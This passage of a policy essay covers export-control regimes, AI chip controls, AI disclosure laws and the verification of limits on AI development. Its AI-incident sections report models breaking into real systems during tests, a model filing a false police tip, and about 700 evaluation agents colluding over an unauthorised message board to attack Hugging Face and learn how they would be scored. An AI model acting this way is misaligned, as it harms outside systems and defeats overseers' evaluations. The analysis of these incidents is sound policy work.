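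COCOM's members saw little reason to keep it after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they closed it in March 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia as a founding member. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) make each decision to sell "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

Two older groups fall between these designs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main suppliers of nuclear equipment, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from Western ingredients. Both groups have a rule against undercutting. A member should consult another member before selling something that member has refused to sell, but it may still make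 the sale afterwards.

| Group | Can a member stop another's sale? | What members tell each other |
|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1950–1994 | Yes | Proposed sales of embargoed goods, before they happen |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No, but they should consult | Refusals |
| Australia Group | No, but they should consult | Refusals |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Refusals, and approvals of the more sensitive items |

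GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found a gap in each of the newer designs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group had a rule against undercutting, but their members did not report the sales they approved, so nobody could easily tell who had broken it. Wassenaar members did report approvals, but only every six months and in totals too broad to reveal a particular sale. They are also supposed to notify one another after licensing a sale that a partner refused, but the notice can come too late to stop the sale and covers only the more sensitive items.

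GAO counted 951 refusals reported to these three groups and a fourth one for missiles, and three countries accounted for two-thirds of them. Depending on the group, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported any. Some may have had nothing to refuse. Australia, France and Japan discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, which left no refusal to report. The United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group, and argued that it had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. Wassenaar members sent only about 36 per cent of their notices on time, although Wassenaar's secretariat said the records were incomplete. The chair of one group thought that even a month's delay gave a buyer plenty of time to find another supplier.

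### Did the notices stop sales?

In December 2000 the Nuclear Suppliers Group held a special meeting about Russia's plan to supply fuel to the Tarapur nuclear power station in India. India had nuclear weapons and allowed inspections at only some of its nuclear plants, and 32 of the 34 members present said that the sale would break Russia's commitments. Russia said the fuel was needed for safety and shipped it in January 2001. The other members knew about the sale before the fuel was shipped but had no way to block it.

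Sales that a notice prevented are harder to find. Between 1998 and 2002 the State Department sent at least 34 protests to 11 other members of the groups about exports they were planning, but it couldn't tell GAO which had worked. Officials did credit the missile group with helping to end programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan, and thought that controls in general had forced other countries to pay more and use older equipment. GAO warned that governments also use other tools against the spread of weapons, so these results may not be due to the groups alone. It added that neither the groups nor the governments it contacted had set explicit criteria for judging the groups' effectiveness. Moreover, those gains came from refusing sales, which governments could have done without notifying one another, though notices can reveal that one buyer is trying several suppliers.

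The network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, shows what such notices miss. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and he went home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan's buyers often ordered ordinary industrial parts. In 1978 they bought inverters, which can control a centrifuge's speed, from a British company, supposedly for a textile mill. The British government added inverters to its control list after a member of parliament asked about the sale, but some had already reached Pakistan.

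Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His associates had a factory in Malaysia make thousands of parts for Libya, which they shipped through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010. No member government received a licence application for those parts, so none had a refusal to report.

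American and British intelligence services uncovered A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network by infiltrating it. In October 2003 officials removed centrifuge parts from a German ship bound for Libya, and that December, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all countries to adopt export controls. Exposure contributed to restraint in this case, but the information came from spying rather than from governments sharing information about sales.

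Researchers disagree about how long controls can delay a nuclear programme. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, has argued that small teams in several countries built simple centrifuges largely by themselves, so refusing to sell the parts won't stop a competent state. But Iran relied for years on an old, unreliable design, partly because it had trouble buying strong steel and carbon fibre for better ones. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but never had a working enrichment plant. Controls probably cause the most delay in countries that lack the engineers to make what they can't buy.

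### Russia inside the groups

Wassenaar also needs unanimous agreement to change its control lists, so one member can keep a new technology off them. Wasil and colleagues note that others have accused Russia of doing this. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some members have adopted new controls without unanimous agreement. By late 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries had restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment under their own laws.

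Wassenaar's reports were not much use against Russia either. Members have to notify one another only about sales to countries outside the arrangement, so they don't have to report refusing a sale to Russia, which is a member.

Governments that wanted to restrict sales to Russia formed a smaller coalition instead. Casey reports that 37 countries committed to controls similar to the American ones. They had an incentive because the United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology but exempted countries that adopted matching rules. Russia still got Western chips through dealers in China, Turkey and elsewhere, though often at higher prices.

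The European Union also names individual organisations. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced restrictions on 15 more Russian entities on 25 November. The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) adds that the EU removed one organisation from its list after the organisation stopped the behaviour in question and gave "credible assurances" about trade with Russia. This is a small case of restraint, and the organisation had a reason to change because being listed carried a penalty.

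Requiring governments to report sales, without letting other members veto them, has led to little identifiable restraint. A former head of Wassenaar's secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", though he thought things would be worse without it. Notices can warn a government that already wants to refuse a sale, but they give it no reason to refuse one it wants to make. On the available evidence, Wassenaar's reports serve only as documentation.

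The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a stronger record, mostly because it also limits sales. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply nuclear equipment only to countries that accept IAEA inspections at all their nuclear plants. GAO credits the group with helping to persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept such inspections in return for nuclear trade. But members can agree to waive the condition, as they did for India in 2008 after the United States urged them to.

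### Advanced AI chips

American controls on AI chips rely more on refusing sales than on exchanging reports. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs, or the equipment for making them. In April 2025 the government also restricted a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, but it relented that summer. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200 if the United States received a quarter of the revenue.

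A seller declares who is buying the chips, but the buyer may be a subsidiary, or may resell the chips or rent them out. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence, even if the subsidiary is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one located in another country.

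A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

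The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. These controls are meant to deny chips to particular countries, but counting chips might also help to verify compliance with an agreed limit on AI development.

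Smugglers evade export licences by lying about the goods or the buyer. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of an invented company. Investigators have also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, though Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation.

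There is no official count of the chips that got through. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips if they were all H100s.

Supporters think the controls have delayed China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced Dutch machines for printing chips, which makes it harder for them to produce good chips in large numbers.

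Critics think the controls are helping China build an industry that will no longer need American chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the argument has some support, since the Chinese government later that year discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have.

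The two effects can occur together. China was already subsidising its chipmakers by 2014, so the controls didn't create its ambition to make its own chips, but they gave Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy from local suppliers. The smuggling and renting suggest that those suppliers couldn't yet meet the demand. If Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner because of the controls, they will be reacting to a ban rather than to anything another government disclosed.

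## AI: what company disclosures have changed so far

Chip controls affect who can train powerful AI models. Most of the rules for companies that already train them require reports but do not restrict the training. Companies now publish far more about dangerous capabilities and accidents than they did two years ago, so it is possible to examine what these disclosures have changed.

### What companies must report

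Before California turned to disclosure, its legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose report led to a much narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill set no standards for what companies disclose.

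SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very expensive training runs reach. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, shows that the company must also follow its framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The company may leave out trade secrets if it describes what it removed and why.

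The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. Since the company writes its own framework, it can also avoid violations by promising less. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner at Encode, which sponsored the law, complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility (both reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

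New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can add to what companies must disclose. The legislature's original bill barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but negotiations with the governor removed that ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

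Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company met its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so they cannot fault it for setting them too low.

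The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the largest ones must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, and order companies to restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It is not known to have ordered a withdrawal. These powers mostly cover models on sale in Europe, so they do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

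On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards to follow in January.

| Rules | Who checks the reports | Can officials stop a model? |
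|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state reviews incident reports, with no audits | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A new state office, with no audits | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Independent auditors from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can test models | Yes, if the model is on the European market |
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | No |

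Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. That standard covers what companies publish, so a company that publishes an alarming assessment and follows its framework can still release the model without violating the standard.

### Incidents that fall outside the law

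California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it, if death or injury results, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Earlier drafts were broader. The Assembly committee's list of concessions to opponents includes a change that limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

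In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody was hurt, so the law probably did not require a report, but Anthropic published one anyway.

Anthropic had found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The company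 might not have discovered the gap in its first search if it had not been preparing evidence for an outsider.

The effects of the mandatory reports are much harder to know. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027, and New York's in 2028. Until then, outsiders cannot count the incidents companies have reported or see whether officials acted on them.

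### What METR could and could not tell the public

Anthropic has let METR, the AI testing organisation, examine its claims about risk several times. Before that, METR ran a wider pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The study examined the danger that AI agents inside the companies might escape control.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates AI research, and said it did not adequately support its conclusion. In an updated review, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The criticism therefore seems to have improved the document, a modest effect that can be traced to a reviewer.

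Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests.

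Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of the new rating that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read an internal version of the report, which included examples, missing from the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts.

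METR then spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

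The estimate depends heavily on how METR measured progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate across different analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that is harder to score may have sped up less.

Readers can't settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed something important, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Companies face the same trade-off between transparency and security that armies do, because data showing how fast a laboratory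 is accelerating may also show its competitors how to accelerate.

In one case, the public can compare the published and private versions of a claim. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, with the caveats that this was more likely too high than too low and that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out this uncertainty, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the omission.

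Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has few staff, shares an office building with employees of AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. These facts are correct, and a bank's supervisors could not work on such terms. Yet METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point, which would be surprising from a captive reviewer. Its weakness showed afterwards, when it could publish a finding but could not make anyone respond to it.

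### Where companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in a June review that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its advantage in finding them was less clear.

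Amodei counts the delay among the safety decisions that cost Anthropic money. The company decided to delay the model's release before outsiders learned of the capability, so public disclosure can't have caused the delay. Disclosure did let the owners of vulnerable software prepare. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

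A second case followed in October, when Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. One model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police treated it as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Along with the report, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company found the problem and chose the remedy itself, though having a remedy to announce makes an embarrassing report easier to publish. None of the American laws would have allowed a regulator to order one.

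A restriction on testing does not slow the development of more capable models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after the summer's incidents. This is the closest thing in the record to restraint in development itself. The incidents prompted the slowdown, and publicity about them may have strengthened the case for it inside the companies. But the only evidence of the slowdown is the companies' own descriptions, and there is no public measurement of how large it was or how long it lasted.

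### The break-in at Hugging Face

In OpenAI's most serious incident, in July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation would score them.

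California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the clearest sign so far that a disclosed incident can lead a government to act, though the court has not ruled and the case has not yet changed how OpenAI works.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret, since Hugging Face could have announced it. The published investigation also revealed how many agents there were, how they had cooperated and what they were after, which all bear on whether the company should have foreseen the attack. Cotra, who works at METR, says that a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. But if a company concludes that letting investigators in helped the state to sue it, the next company with an incident inside its own network may be slower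 to invite them.

Company statements have also become evidence in a broader case. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

### A pledge withdrawn and a threshold met

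In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures kept up with them. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. The same revision introduced the regular risk reports that METR has been reviewing. Anthropic thus moved from a prohibition-first policy towards a transparency-first one.

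Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI, which covers both speed-ups the company has observed and those it expects. The August *Risk Report* (2026) listed an update to this threshold among its policy changes. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had also passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

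Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's publication may have hastened the announcement, and so may the filing itself, because a company selling shares is liable for misleading investors.

Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic might have had to stop after such an announcement, but since February it has not been required to. The company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before the filing, and by early December it was not known to have paused training or withdrawn anything. Amodei instead proposed a law that month that would let the government block risky training and would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger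 model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. That would give the redacted findings to lawmakers, who could legislate a limit. So far the threshold has served only as documentation. Anthropic defined it, revised it, and then reported crossing it, and no outside party was entitled to act on the report.

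The episode was also far from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm can restrain itself because it sees when the other exceeds a pace both accept. Anthropic's threshold was its own, so a rival that learned the company had crossed it had no agreement to invoke and learned mostly that Anthropic was moving fast.

### Did publication speed up rivals?

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence assumes that competitors would use it. Cotra offers some support for this. She says companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers learn about one another mainly from public papers and reports. She has often talked to researchers who read rivals' safety documents to learn how to train or monitor their own models. But she was describing safety work, and she thinks the documents contain too little practical detail to be as useful as they could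 be.

The best example of racing is a product launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company published the model's impressive scores but hid its method and the model's full reasoning. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a comparable model, and in January 2025 it published its method, which other developers quickly copied. OpenAI's announcement showed rivals that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had shown governments that an atomic bomb could work. But a company that wants customers will advertise what its product can do with or without a disclosure law. SB 53 adds little to what companies already advertise, since most of what it requires them to disclose concerns risks and how they manage them.

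METR's estimate gives a reason to doubt that copying explains the recent acceleration. If AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up at Anthropic, everything else, including ideas taken from rivals, accounts for about 20 per cent. METR is very unsure of its estimate and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Rivalry could also still be a motive. Fear of falling behind could explain why a company puts so much computing power into automating its research, and the resulting speed-up would be counted as AI assistance.

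The race models suggest that news about who is ahead can influence a race even when it reveals no method. After the White House Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which suggests that it thinks a lot about where it stands. The published evidence has also led some people to favor slowing down. Cotra credits the incidents and the apparent acceleration with persuading researchers and company leaders that the industry should do so soon. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

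No company is known to have changed its plans because of a particular risk report or incident disclosure from a competitor. Companies don't publish minutes of the meetings where they would discuss this, so the lack of examples proves little. The evidence that disclosure leads companies to race is much stronger for product launches, which would have been made public anyway, than for the reports that laws and safety policies have added.

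### Whether reporting should come first

Cotra argues that people are trying to verify safety claims before anyone knows what a good claim looks like. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control, and companies' statements are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy one another's precautions, scientists with no stake in faster AI development could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the evaluators did good work. She expects this to lead to shared standards that governments enforce across the industry and between countries. Until then, she thinks companies should slow down voluntarily where safety requires it.

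Her account of the science is persuasive. Without agreed measures, the laws now in force mostly hold companies to standards the companies invent. But history is less encouraging about whether reporting leads to shared standards. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange reports, and the convention still has no inspectors. Reports can supply the information for a standard, but someone also has to want one, and the reports may reduce the pressure for it by making the technology look supervised.

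That worry underlies much of the criticism of Anthropic, which publishes more about its risks than most of its competitors. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement says that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the pledge it dropped in February. By 24 November they had counted over 1,000 signatures, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to advance faster. Applied to disclosure, the criticism is that candid reports let a company look responsible while it does what it warns about.

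In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argues that a company can raise industry standards by showing that careful development is possible, and that it has far more influence at the frontier than behind it. He lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards among its sacrifices, and concedes that it made mistakes. Calvin's list of mistakes included a letter to Congress that blamed the break-ins on the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals, which Anthropic later walked back. The argument for staying at the frontier is hard to test because every company in a race can make it. A company could make the argument testable by saying in advance what finding would cause it to stop, as Anthropic's 2023 promise tried to do.

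In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less concerned with who wins the race. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations put those abilities to use, which will take longer. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a disclosure can be valuable even if the developer changes nothing, as long as hospitals, banks and software maintainers learn of a danger in time to protect themselves.

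Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview is an early test of that idea, with mixed results. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

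## AI: whether limits on development could be checked

If governments went beyond reporting rules and limited the training of AI models, someone would have to check that developers kept to the limit. If the United States and China agreed on such a limit, each would want to check the other.

### A ban and an advance notice

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, think that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it until scientists know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join.

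The draft measures a training run by the number of computing operations it uses. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how large a run must be to be dangerous. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

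Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, an H100 can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 would need a week to reach the monitored level of computation and about two years to reach the banned level. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these would let developers build stronger models within the limit.

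Daley describes a lighter arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. Each could train a model of any size, provided it declared the run and let monitors follow it. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips, and ask for access if they didn't match.

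Daley's transparency-first arrangement forbids only secrecy, whereas the draft treaty uses disclosure to back a prohibition. Daley thinks advance notice could appeal to rivals who both fear surprise, but he admits that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give notice. Advance notice also reveals how far along a country is, and in the race models that information can make a close race more dangerous.

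### Finding the chips

Both arrangements depend on knowing where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking the declared uses of computing power and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq were good at checking declared nuclear activities but missed a weapons programme because they weren't looking for undeclared ones.

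*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a cheating government could spread a training run over many small sites. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips there. For chips already in use, inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start this at once if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

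Undeclared chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them with sales records, electricity-use data, intelligence and challenge inspections. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was withholding some chips. China would have a particular reason to withhold some, since a full declaration would have to include the restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into the country. Satellites can help find a large undeclared building, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

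A chip could also report its location. It would respond to messages from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response would prove that the chip was near the server. The chip would sign its responses with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Checking what the chips did

A data centre could log every job its chips perform. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log, then subtract the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done. If the remainder was too small for a banned run, the data centre would pass. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

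Accounting for chip use resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, and it has the same difficulty with small gaps in large totals. A lower limit on training runs requires more complete accounts. A data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a run of that size at half speed would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of the total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's work to rule out one banned run, and a cheat could still spread a run over several months. If the limit were 10^26, the whole data centre would need almost four months to reach it, so a gap of a few per cent would hardly matter.

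Rerunning jobs also requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", so researchers have proposed other ways to see what chips are doing:

| Method | What it would do | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Reveal hidden sites or false logs | Available now, but how well they would work is unclear |
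| Slow links between groups of chips | Let the chips answer users' questions but not train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Compare the chip's memory with the job in the log | Under two years for one version, which could fit existing chips |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips, and power meters | Show work that is missing from the log | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
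| Security features inside the chip | Give the fullest record of its work | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Slowing the links between groups of chips would hinder training a model far more than using it, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

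Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. They expect that states could eventually check limits on AI development in six largely independent ways, so a state that cheated would have to get past all six. But nobody has built or stress-tested many of the devices this would require. Until someone does, they expect that a state could get around the methods that rely on hardware, leaving only those that rely on people.

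The chances that insiders would reveal a secret project depend on how many people it needs and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict, so governments could interview many of them. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it employed tens of thousands of people and its first important defector left more than fifteen years after it began to expand.

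### Visible data centres and mixed uses

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to detect cheating without revealing too much else. Large training runs are relatively easy to detect because they need thousands of chips, a lot of power and cooling, and months of supplies from a few companies. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing a very large data centre.

Checking limits on AI development could expose secrets, because the same data centre may serve paying customers, scientists, spies and the army. Daley notes that an inspector checking the size of one training run could learn which sites do national security work and how quickly the country could gather more computing power. He places AI between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where peaceful and military work look alike.

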